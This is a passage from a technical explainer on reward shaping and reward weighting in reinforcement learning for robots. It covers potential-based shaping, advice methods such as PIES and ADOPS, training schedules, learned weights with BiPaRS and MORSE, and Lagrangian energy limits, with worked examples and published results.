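### Why no other form is always safe

The theorem also states that only shaping rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged in every environment and for every task reward. Other shaping rewards may still leave it unchanged in a particular environment.

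For example, a bonus of 0.1 per forward step doesn't change the best policy in the corridor above, because pacing is worth about 5 and reaching the goal is worth 10. But suppose a stiff door blocks the goal and opens only once in 200 attempts. Trying the door repeatedly is then worth about 3.4, so pacing becomes the better choice. Designers can check for this if they know about the door, but without knowledge of the environment they can rely only on the potential-based form.

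The original proof of necessity allowed any state to follow any other, so a robot could teleport. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved the same result from the weaker assumption that whenever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Other forms of shaping are therefore still not safe when we know that a robot moves only between neighbouring positions but don't know where the walls are.

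They compare a potential-based reward to a force such as gravity, for which the energy needed to move an object depends only on where it starts and ends. This leads to a simple check: if two routes of two steps each share the same start and end states but have different total discounted shaping rewards, the shaping reward is not potential-based.

With the original bonus of 1, stepping forward and then back earns 1, while stepping back and then forward earns 0.99. With $\Phi$ equal to minus the distance, both orders earn 0.0597 from distance 3. Passing the check everywhere is enough proof if any two steps from the same state can be followed by steps that lead to the same state.

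One-time bonuses keep the agent from pacing endlessly, but they don't meet this condition. Wang and colleagues, who studied rewards written by language models, note that such a bonus can still change which trajectory is best. If the reward for reaching a goal is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a five-step detour lowers the goal's discounted value by only about 0.5, so a one-time bonus of 1 is enough to make the detour worthwhile. Bonuses that repeat at every step are a more direct problem because they can reward the agent for delaying the end of the episode.

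### What happens at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after $T$ steps, no later step cancels the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. The agent would keep the potential of its final state, and could gain by ending the episode in a state with high potential. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), this includes the last state before a time limit cuts off the episode.

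The leftover can be large when the discount factor is high and the episode is short. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it can be as much as 61% of the largest score after 50 steps, but at most 3.9% after 324 steps.

Setting the potential to zero at terminal states preserves the best policy but can create a strange reward on the last step. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a grid world with lava, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, so the agent gets an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while a step toward the goal gives at most 0.12.

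Dying and reaching the goal both give a discounted shaping total of 1, so they differ only in task reward. An agent that stays alive at the halfway point will also collect another 0.5 over the rest of the episode. However, this reward arrives gradually and an untrained critic does not predict it, so the lava can look attractive early in training.

Adding 1 to every non-terminal score reverses the sign of this shaping reward. The change lowers the shaping reward by 0.01 on ordinary steps and by 1 on a step that ends the episode. Entering the lava now gives −0.5, but the final step to the goal also gives −0.88 before the task reward is added. The goal reward must exceed 0.88 for that step's total reward to be positive. If value estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a task reward, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every non-terminal score to lie between zero and the goal reward.

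### Preferences that disappear

Potential-based shaping repairs guidance rewards that conflict with the task. It cannot express something the designer wants for its own sake, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total under every policy.

For example, suppose a designer turns an energy penalty into a potential, with $\Phi$ equal to minus the energy used so far in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that spends one unit of energy on its first step loses 0.99 immediately. It then gains 0.01 on every later step, because discounting shrinks the next state's negative potential. These gains add up to 0.99 after discounting, so the shaping doesn't penalize wasted energy overall. If the designer wants an efficient robot, the energy term must remain an ordinary penalty.

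The same applies to the small speed penalty that stopped the Franka arm's joints from drifting in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If a potential based on joint speed replaced the penalty, the joints could drift again under the best policy.

Shaping also doesn't change the break-even success rate. If a robot succeeds in 2% of its attempts and loses reward on average by trying, it will still lose the same amount relative to standing still, because both choices receive the same total shaping reward. A good potential may help the robot improve faster while it is still trying, but the robot still has an incentive to stop.

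### Means treated as ends

The opposite mistake is to reward a useful intermediate state as though it were the goal. Marklund and colleagues analyse this mistake using an example with three states. At each step in the common state, the agent has a small chance of reaching the intermediate state. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to the goal if the agent moves on. The goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state.

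Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1% and the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step. The designer then gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Now the agent earns 5 per step by staying there, but only about 1.03 on average by moving on. It therefore stays forever and loses 1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

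Their theorem covers much smaller errors. If the designer's reward includes any fixed share of a state's long-term value, however small, the agent ends up with this worst result once the goal reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough. An environment is vulnerable when highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in a state that has good prospects but a poor reward of its own. A peg-insertion task plausibly meets both conditions if the robot must wait for a new part after each insertion but can hold a peg above the hole indefinitely.

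If the 5 were the intermediate state's potential, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent would receive about 5 for entering that state and lose 0.05 for each step it stayed. When it moved on, it would lose the 5 and receive the 100. To make this repair, the designer has to know which part of the reward is guidance.

A reward learned from human choices may not allow that separation. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by where they lead, a standard learning method recovers the long-term value of each state and treats it as the reward. They cite an agent with a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder it had to use to fetch a key, and stayed there.

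### Why safe guidance can still slow learning

The theorem applies to the exact values of policies and doesn't guarantee how quickly an algorithm will find the best one. If PPO's advantage estimates were exact, potential-based shaping would not change its updates, so shaping can help only while those estimates are inaccurate.

Suppose an untrained critic gives every state a value of zero. A one-step estimate of the advantage is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which starts out as $r$. With shaping, the estimate starts out as $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, as if the critic's initial values were $\Phi$. Wiewiora proved a form of this equivalence in 2003 for Q-learning with a table of values. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, or to policies that depend on the absolute size of the values.

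The agent's initial value estimates matter even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid world. The best action then has a shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. When the estimates started at 1, every action turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all repeatedly. When they started at −1, poor actions could turn out better than estimated, and the agent could keep repeating them. The agent did not converge within 100,000 steps in either case. It learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, but took longer to settle than when they started at 0.01.

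For the first update, an action's estimate rises only if

$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}},$$

where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting estimate. The researchers corrected a mismatch by adding the same constant to every non-terminal score, which shifts every ordinary reward equally. In a grid world where only the goal paid reward, agents converged within 250,000 steps only when this constant matched the starting values.

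When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant caused a new problem. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and initial values of zero, the constant is −20, so ending an episode in any way yields a reward of about 20. Some agents learned to return to wherever the time limit had stopped them before, while others converged quickly.

The same correction helped a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm for discrete actions, learn Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. But neural networks start with varied estimates, roughly between −1 and 1 in these tests, and their estimates for unvisited states can change during training.

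#### When a small retreat earns reward

Discounting can also give small movements the wrong sign. The derivation in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which concerns robot manipulation, treats the shaping formula as a discrete version of a continuous-time equation. For short time steps, the shaping reward per second is approximately

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} - \lambda\Phi,$$

where $\lambda$ is the discount rate per second. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance $d$ to the target, this equals the speed of approach plus $\lambda d$. A hand that retreats more slowly than $\lambda d$ still earns positive shaping reward.

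For an arm with 60 control steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is about 0.6. At half a metre from the target, the arm earns reward even while retreating, provided it moves at less than 0.3 metres per second. The total returns still satisfy the theorem, but an agent with a poor critic may respond to the immediate reward. Positive potentials instead penalise progress that is too slow.

Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential can avoid both faults for arbitrarily small steps. They reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially with the score. If the potential is 32 raised to a score between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, every step that lowers the score has a negative shaping reward, and every step that raises it by more than 0.003 has a positive one.

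### Potentials that change or depend on the action

A potential can change during training if the formula uses the right version at each end of a step. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the safe form is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

The agent then receives the same score on arriving in $s'$ as it gives back on leaving, so the terms still cancel. The designer can take the potential from value estimates, human feedback or any other source available at the time.

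Replay buffers complicate this guarantee for SAC and TD3. If the software updates only the arrival score of a stored transition, the scores no longer cancel, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this from recomputing both scores with the current potential, which gives a valid fixed shaping reward until the next recomputation. Each recomputation leaves the best policy unchanged, but the critic has to learn new values.

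A potential can also depend on the action, so it can encode advice such as "turn left here". Shaping then lowers each action value by $\Phi(s,a)$. Because this amount differs between actions, the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one, so the agent must add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses.

#### The flaw in converting arbitrary advice

Designers often find it easier to write advice as a reward than as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that automatically converts any advice reward into a potential. The method trains a second value function on the advice reward with the sign reversed. Once this function has converged, its change from step to step matches the advice on average. They argued that the best policy would not change if the second function started at zero.

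*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified an error in the proof. The current potential shifts the action values at every step, and it does not stay at zero. In a two-by-two grid world with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent never learned the best policy, even with much more random exploration.

Adding back the current potential fixed the error but removed the benefit. Even with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. The second function became more negative for recommended actions as training went on, so the correction subtracted more than earlier shaping rewards had added, in effect penalizing those actions.

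### PIES and ADOPS

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its ordinary action values from the task reward alone and a separate set of values from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \xi\,Q_{\text{advice}}(s,a),$$

where $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. After that, the advice has no influence, so bad advice can delay learning but should not determine the final policy. In tests on small grid worlds and on balancing a pole, PIES learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. The researchers tuned the speed of the decline to the quality of the advice, using 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice in the smallest test. A designer usually doesn't know the quality beforehand.

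An agent may also need guidance for longer than PIES provides. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. PIES did well at first, but as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, its score dropped and never recovered.

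Another method let the agent keep its exploration bonuses until the end of the episode, then cancelled them all with a penalty. Training failed because, with discounting, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000.

Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), lets the shaping total differ between actions. It changes the shaping reward only when that reward would reverse the judgement of the task reward. Separate critics estimate the task values, $Q_E$ and $V_E$, and the future shaping reward, $V_I$. For a shaping reward $F$, the correction is

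$$
F_2 = \begin{cases}
\min(0,\; D - \epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E,\\
\max(0,\; D) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E,
\end{cases}
\qquad D = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F,
$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The first case lowers the shaping reward of an action that is worse than average for the task, if the action would otherwise look at least as good as average overall. The second raises the shaping reward of a good action that would otherwise look worse than average.

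For example, suppose an action has a task value of 9 in a state where the average is 10. The expected shaping return is 2 on average but 5 after this action. The action's total is therefore 14, against an average of 12, so the agent would favor an action that is worse than average for the task. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 2, which brings the action's total just below 12. The corrected advantage then has the same sign as the task advantage, although its size can differ.

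The proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it. Critics are least accurate early in training, so the researchers also tried phasing in the correction. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than the exploration bonus alone, and all versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES. Montezuma's Revenge has discrete actions, so these results do not show how well the method works on robots. On robots, uneven critic errors like those in Safety Gym could lead ADOPS to correct the wrong actions.

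### A humanoid learns to run

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid. PPO controlled the robot's ten leg joints, and the basic reward scored how well the robot followed speed and turning commands, with penalties for effort and abrupt actions. One version added direct rewards for an upright body, a height near 0.60 metres, and well-aligned legs. Another used the same three quantities as potentials. The researchers trained each version ten times and compared the results using only the basic reward.

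All versions reached similar performance within 1,000 iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher return, but the researchers describe the gain as marginal. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward.

The largest difference appeared when they varied the weight of one shaping term at a time from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed far less with potential-based terms than with direct rewards. At high weights, direct rewards made the robot sacrifice the commanded movement to satisfy the shaping term. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. The theorem may explain why performance was less sensitive to the weight of potential-based terms. Scaling a direct reward scales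 its gradient, whereas the exact gradient of a potential-based term stays at zero. The error in estimating that gradient still grows with the weight, so some sensitivity remains.

Expressing a preference as a potential weakens it, as the results for body height show. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the direct reward and 0.639 metres with the potential. If the robot had really needed to run at 0.60 metres, the direct reward would have been the right choice.

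Both kinds of shaping corrected an odd gait in which the robot turned its legs inward and often fell in fast turns. A potential can do this because training in practice rarely finds the best policy, and the potential can influence which policy training ends with.

The experiment did not use the exact form from the theorem. Discounting the potential made training unstable, so the researchers set $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping term while PPO continued to use 0.99. The difference is easy to calculate:

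$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

Their term was therefore a true potential-based reward plus a direct reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. The direct reward is small, but it grows with the weight and can change the best policy. The advantage is that a robot that stays in place receives no shaping reward, and one that retreats always receives a negative one.

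### Guidance from a model that makes mistakes

A more recent test used potentials that were often wrong. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), a model that processes images and text compared pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm and labelled which was closer to the goal. A second network learned a potential from these labels while SAC trained the arm. The software recomputed all stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changed. The comparison method added the learned score directly to the task reward.

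The task reward was 1 for each step with the object in its goal position. With this reward alone, many runs never found the goal. The potential improved average learning on all five tasks in the main comparison, which included pressing a button and opening a microwave. The direct version did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. On the button task, the potential led to faster learning than a hand-designed reward with access to exact positions, although only 59% of the model's judgements were correct.

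On two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the judgements were no better than chance. The potential-based agents still did slightly better than those with only the task reward, while the agents that received the score directly did worse. Each result comes from five runs.

The researchers then replaced the model with artificial judgements of controlled accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. When most judgements were wrong, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than without shaping, but they still learned the task, even when every judgement was wrong. The theorem gives reason to hope for this result but does not guarantee it for SAC with a neural network. Clear gains in learning speed began at 60% accuracy.

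## Changing or learning the weights during training

A penalty that keeps an unskilled robot from discovering how to do its task may do no harm once the robot has learned the task, so the penalty's best weight can change during training. A designer can raise the penalties on a schedule, let an algorithm learn the weights, or set a limit on energy or speed and let the algorithm find a weight that enforces it. These methods differ in whether the agent ends up training on the reward the designer wrote and whether the changing weights keep its behaviour from settling.

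### Task terms first, penalties later

In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag and colleagues tested a two-stage schedule with SAC and TD3. The penalty terms have weight $w$ and the task terms have weight $1-w$. Training starts at $w = 0$. When the task reward levels off, $w$ increases linearly to its target over 200,000 steps and then stays there.

The software fits a line to the recent history of the task reward and treats the reward as levelled off when the slope is close to zero. The task reward must also exceed 1.5 times what random actions earn. Without that condition, the switch could happen at the start of training, when the curve is flat because the agent has not begun to learn.

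Experience from the first stage stays usable because the replay buffer stores the reward terms separately. A stored transition with a task reward of 0.8 and a penalty of −0.4 has a combined reward of 0.8 in the first stage and $0.75 \times 0.8 - 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5$ when $w$ reaches 0.25.

The researchers added penalties to three sets of simulated tasks. In four ManiSkill3 tasks, a robot arm handled objects, with penalties for large actions, abrupt changes in action and abrupt changes in joint speed. In 12 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, which use simple bodies, the penalty was for large actions. In the third set, a mobile robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, with extra terms for driving smoothly, keeping a set speed and staying near a planned path. The researchers used the same schedule settings for all three sets.

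| Benchmark | Measure | Full reward from the start | Two-stage schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3, $w = 0.25$ | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, average over $w = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, $w = 0.5$ | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |

One of the largest gains came in a task where a finger must spin an object. The ordinary algorithms did not learn the task at all, while the agents trained in two stages performed almost perfectly.

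#### What the schedule cannot repair

On ManiSkill3, a penalty weight of 0.25 already sharply reduced the success rates of ordinary SAC and TD3. At 0.5, the two-stage agents' success rates fell too, but stayed above those of the ordinary agents. At 0.75, all the methods ended near 0% success.

At 0.75, standing still may earn a higher final reward than even a skilled policy would, or the policy may have lost a skill during training that was still worth keeping. Scoring the policy from the end of the first stage under the final weights would help distinguish these cases.

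The mobile robot is a clearer example of a faulty final reward. Reaching the goal earned 10, but when the researchers counted this reward among the task terms, the factor $1-w$ cut it to 5 at $w = 0.5$. The SAC agent could then earn more by collecting the other terms than by reaching the goal. The researchers fixed this by keeping the goal reward at 10 throughout.

#### Which parts of the schedule matter

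The exact timing made little difference. On five tasks, switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the automatic rule. Switching after 250,000 steps worked less well but still clearly beat training on the full reward from the start. Two other automatic rules, which triggered the switch when the task reward or the critic's estimate reached a fixed value, never did so on a swimming task, so that agent never trained with the penalties. Slower switches worked slightly better, but even an instant switch gave similar results.

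The evidence is less consistent on whether the networks or the buffer carry the skill from one stage to the next. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, an earlier version of the work, Freitag and colleagues found that the networks trained in the first stage mattered most and that emptying the buffer changed little. In the later version, resetting the networks or emptying the buffer made training less stable after the switch, but final performance was similar. Perhaps either is enough, since the networks contain the skill and the buffer contains examples of it.

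That last test used only two random seeds and two tasks, and the other results used three seeds. On a peg-lifting task, the two-stage TD3 agent's total reward averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so differences on single tasks can easily be noise.

#### The final reward and drift

This schedule ends with the reward the designer wrote, but it can still produce a different policy from ordinary training. When the arm had to pull a cube, the two-stage agents did the task at least as well as the ordinary ones, but their total reward was slightly lower (0.37, compared with 0.41 for SAC). If that difference is real, the schedule led to a policy that scores lower on the designer's reward. A designer who prefers this policy should raise the weight on the task.

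The schedule causes drift only while $w$ is rising, so the designer should plot the total reward with the final weights during that time. If a policy has a task score of 0.9 and a penalty score of −0.4, the total with the current weights falls from 0.9 to 0.575 as $w$ goes from 0 to 0.25, even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. Even a slow schedule cannot prevent a sudden change of behaviour if the weight passes a point where two very different policies have the same total reward.

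Other projects adjust a penalty according to progress. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *Effort Weight Adaptation*, a heuristic schedule of this kind for simulated walking, where keeping effort low conflicts with the other goals of a natural gait.

#### A schedule that hardly helped

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) found in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward schedule made almost no difference when they trained a simulated truck to drive 2.2 km along a busy motorway. They used PPO to choose among eight actions, such as changing lane or keeping a longer gap. The reward was based on real prices in euros. It subtracted the cost of the driver's time, the cost of electricity, and 1,000 euros for a collision or near collision, and it added 2.78 euros for arriving.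 Driving faster reduces the driver's cost but uses more electricity.

The schedule introduced these terms in three stages. The table gives success rates averaged over five trained agents, first with the raw costs and then with the time and electricity costs divided by the distance covered in each step.

| Reward | Success with raw costs | Success with costs per distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: safety and driver's time | 44.80% | 57.45% |
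| Stage 2: electricity added | 10.35% | 49.15% |
| Stage 3: payment for arriving added | 7.15% | 73.50% |
| Full reward from the start | 2.50% | 73.25% |

Dividing by distance raised success far more than the schedule did. With raw costs, the truck's average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second when the electricity cost was introduced, and the payment for arriving came too late to reverse the drop.

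The truck's training introduced most of the costs first and the reward for finishing last, the opposite of the order in the robot experiments, so the result does not contradict them. Pathare and colleagues also found a simpler repair. Without any schedule, multiplying the payment for arriving by 36 raised the success rate from 3.6% to 98.8%. The average cost of a trip also fell, from 6.88 to 3.58 euros, because slow trips cost more in driver wages. However, both successful repairs changed the final reward, so it no longer measured the truck's profit in euros.

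### Learning the weights in an outer loop

With a schedule, the designer still has to choose the final weights. Bi-level methods instead search for the weights with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the policy on the current weighted reward, and the outer loop adjusts the weights so the resulting policy scores better on a separate measure of success.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a version called BiPaRS. The designer supplies a true reward $r$ and an extra term $f$ that may or may not help. The policy trains on $r + zf$, and the outer loop learns the weight $z$, which can differ between states and actions.

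The outer loop needs to know how the policy responds to a change in $z$. One of their three methods looks a single policy update ahead. For one weight and a learning rate $\alpha$, that update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,(g_r + z\,g_f),$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the two terms. Raising $z$ slightly moves the new parameters along $\alpha g_f$, so the true return changes at the rate

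$$\frac{dJ_r}{dz} = \alpha\; g_r(\theta') \cdot g_f(\theta).$$

For small updates, this slope has the same sign as the cosine between the two gradients, so the outer loop raises the weight on $f$ when the terms agree and lowers it when they conflict. For example, with gradients of length 1, a cosine of −0.9 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the slope is −0.009. A term that keeps conflicting with the true reward can end up with a negative weight.

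This is useful when $f$ is a misleading shaping reward. In one test, an agent balancing a pole on a cart lost 0.1 whenever it made the pole more upright. With this term simply added to the true reward, the agent performed poorly throughout training. BiPaRS learned negative weights, which turned the term into helpful guidance. With continuous actions, its two better versions kept the pole up for around 180 of 200 steps.

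The outer loop can also override a penalty that expresses a real preference. In tests of BiPaRS on five simulated robots, the extra term favoured low joint torque, which conflicted with the true reward. On the one-legged Hopper, the two better versions of BiPaRS first reduced the torque and then increased it again, because low torque did not help the robot hop. This was the right result for the experiment, whose only goal was the true reward. But a designer who wants to protect the motors would need to include torque in the true reward, because the outer loop optimises only that reward.

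The three methods trade accuracy against computing time. The method that needs the least computing time gives the weight to the policy as an extra input, so that the software can measure the policy's response directly. The one-update method also needs gradients of the policy for every sample in the batch. The method that needs the most computing time also tracks how all earlier changes of the weights affected the current policy. When the extra term was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the policy learned faster with a single weight for all states than with any of the three methods. Weights that depended on the state had an advantage only when the term was helpful in some states and harmful in others.

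#### Searching many weights at once

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to rewards with up to nine terms. Its method, MORSE, scores an episode 1 if the robot completes the task and stays within limits on quantities such as action size or speed, and 0 otherwise. Success now includes moving gently, so the outer loop cannot discard that preference.

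MORSE asks how the fully trained policy would move if the weights changed. The opposing peaks in Illustration 2 show the calculation. The slope of that reward is $h = -(x - (2w-1))$, and training ends where $h = 0$. For $h$ to stay at zero when $w$ changes, the final policy $x^*$ must move at the rate

$$\frac{dx^*}{dw} = -\frac{\partial h/\partial w}{\partial h/\partial x} = -\frac{2}{-1} = 2.$$

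This agrees with the solution $x^* = 2w - 1$. If the success measure were highest at $x = 0.6$, the outer loop would move $w$ to 0.8. For a neural network, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a very large matrix of second derivatives. MORSE approximates this inverse with the first few terms of a series. The formula holds only if the policy has converged, so the researchers advise training it until it levels off before each weight change.

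Following this gradient can fail when success is rare, because a policy that never succeeds gives no information about which weights would be better. In a difficult version of the pole-balancing task, adjusting the weights by gradient alone reached 30% success. Resetting the weights after every five updates raised this to 50%, about as good as the best weights from a grid search.

MORSE therefore jumps to new weights when progress stalls, and does so more often when the success rate is low. It samples many candidates and favours those that differ from the weights it has already tried. It also resets the policy, because a policy that has settled into one behaviour explores too little to adapt to the new reward.

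In tests with PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, with eight seeds each, MORSE generally reached success rates similar to those of hand-tuned weights and did better than gradient updates alone. This advantage grew when the weights could range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

The comparison with hand-tuned weights is an easier test than it seems, because MORSE relied on the earlier tuning for achievable limits in the success measure. To set those limits, the researchers trained a policy with the hand-tuned weights and recorded its behaviour. On the MuJoCo tasks, they chose limits that this policy met in over 90% of episodes. For a new robot, the designer would have to find achievable limits another way.

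#### What the outer loop costs

Each set of weights needs enough training to be judged fairly. For a four-legged robot with nine reward terms, MORSE could jump to new weights at most once every 250 training epochs, or about 20 times in a run of 5,000. With shorter intervals, it discarded good weights before the policy had adapted to them, and with longer ones, it tried too few sets of weights. On the MuJoCo tasks, training ran for 20 million simulation steps with the wider range of weights, compared with 5 million with the narrower range. Each run still took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card, so MORSE is practical in a fast simulator but would be impractical on a physical robot.

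Choosing unfamiliar weights rather than random ones may also be unnecessary. On artificial test functions, jumping to unfamiliar weights gave an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for random jumps and 0.66 for no jumps. The difference between unfamiliar and random weights is small compared with the variation between runs.

When the weights are learned, the weighted reward is only a means of improving the outer measure of success, so the designer must include everything that matters in that measure. MORSE, for example, gives no credit for using less torque than the limit allows.

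Learned weights can also cause drift for as long as the outer loop runs. When Xie and colleagues had MORSE jump to new weights at fixed intervals regardless of success, it moved away from good weights and final performance fell. The full method jumps less often as success rises, but it still makes small changes.

A designer can remove this source of drift by freezing the learned weights and training a new policy from scratch. The researchers ran MORSE eight times on a simple version of a simulated quadcopter task, then used each set of weights to train new policies with varying quadcopter masses and starting positions. These policies performed about as well as those trained with hand-tuned weights, so the weights were useful outside the run that produced them.

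### Replacing a penalty weight with a limit

A designer may know how much power a motor can take without knowing how much tracking accuracy one joule is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the first kind of knowledge. The designer sets a limit $b$ on an expected cost $C$, and the algorithm maximises the task return $J$ among policies that respect the limit. A common method is to maximise

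$$J - \lambda\,(C - b)$$

and to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ after each policy update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(C - b)\bigr).$$

The multiplier acts as a penalty weight that rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is below it.

*ECO* sets an energy limit of 60 joules for a small humanoid in a 24-second episode. The multiplier starts at 0 and $\beta$ is 0.001. If the first policy uses 100 joules, the multiplier becomes $0.001 \times (100 - 60) = 0.04$. If the next uses 90 joules, it rises to 0.07. A policy that uses 50 joules would then lower it to 0.06. *ECO* uses the Adam optimiser for this step, so its actual changes differ in size from these. The paper prints the update with a minus sign before $\beta$, which must be an error, since the multiplier would then fall whenever the robot used too much energy.

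A multiplier that starts at zero acts as a kind of automatic schedule, because the robot can begin to learn the task before the penalty becomes large. However, the robot breaks the limit early in training, which may be acceptable in simulation but can damage real hardware.

If the designer really wants a limit, the final objective is the one they wrote. Freitag and colleagues object that energy use and smoothness often have no natural limit, and that using less energy and moving more smoothly are simply better. With a limit of 60 joules, a multiplier gives the robot no lasting incentive to use only 40.

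#### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the robot's cost falls back to the limit. By then it can be much larger than necessary, which makes the robot overcorrect. The multiplier then falls slowly, and the cost may exceed the limit again.

Suppose the task return is $-0.05(E - 100)^2$, where $E$ is the energy the robot uses, and the limit is 60 joules. The policy and the multiplier then change at the rates

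$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -0.1\,(E - 100) - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \beta\,(E - 60).$$

A multiplier of 4 would hold the energy at the limit of 60 joules. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a start at 100 joules, the energy reaches the limit after about 9 units of time, but by then the multiplier has climbed to 9, so the energy falls to 42 joules. It then rises to 68 and continues to swing by smaller and smaller amounts. With $\beta = 0.0025$, the energy doesn't swing, but it takes about 95 units of time to come within 2 joules of the limit.

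Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised that the ordinary update is integral control, an engineering method that responds to the accumulated error. They added one term that responds to the present error and another for how fast the constrained quantity is changing. In the example, adding $0.3\,(E - 60)$ to the multiplier while keeping $\beta = 0.04$ almost removes the overshoot. The energy reaches the limit after 10 units of time and dips only 1 joule below it.

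The accumulated part can still grow too fast when the limit is tight and the first policies exceed it by a lot. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum of past errors with a running average. This keeps the multiplier smaller, but if the cost stayed exactly at the limit, the average error would fall to zero and so would the penalty. The penalty lasts only if the cost stays above the limit, so the robot settles somewhat above it. In the example, if the multiplier is 0.3 times the settled error, the robot ends at 70 joules instead of 60.

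Damping cannot help when no fixed weight produces the desired compromise. Suppose the taxi from the earlier example must give at least one ride in neighbourhood B and otherwise maximises its rides in A. While the multiplier is below 1.5, the best plan is three rides in A and none in B, which violates the requirement. Above 1.5, the best plan is two rides in B and none in A, which exceeds the requirement. The multiplier keeps oscillating around 1.5, and the taxi keeps switching between these two plans. It averages one ride in B, as required, but never adopts the plan with one ride in each neighbourhood. The changing weight causes permanent drift, and stopping training at any moment leaves a policy that serves only one neighbourhood.

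#### Energy limits on a walking humanoid

*ECO* is among the most detailed recent tests of a multiplier in locomotion. The humanoid, BRUCE, is 70 cm tall and had to walk at 0.1 metres per second, with limits on energy use and on asymmetry between its left and right steps. The test included ten training runs at each of three learning rates for the multiplier, from 0.001 to 0.1. The multiplier made energy use fluctuate at first, but energy use then settled near 60 joules.

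The researchers also trained ordinary PPO with nine fixed penalty weights. Low weights did not reduce energy use enough, and high weights made the robot unstable. On the physical robot, the policy trained with limits averaged 1.75 watts, compared with 3.91 watts for PPO, at almost the same speed.

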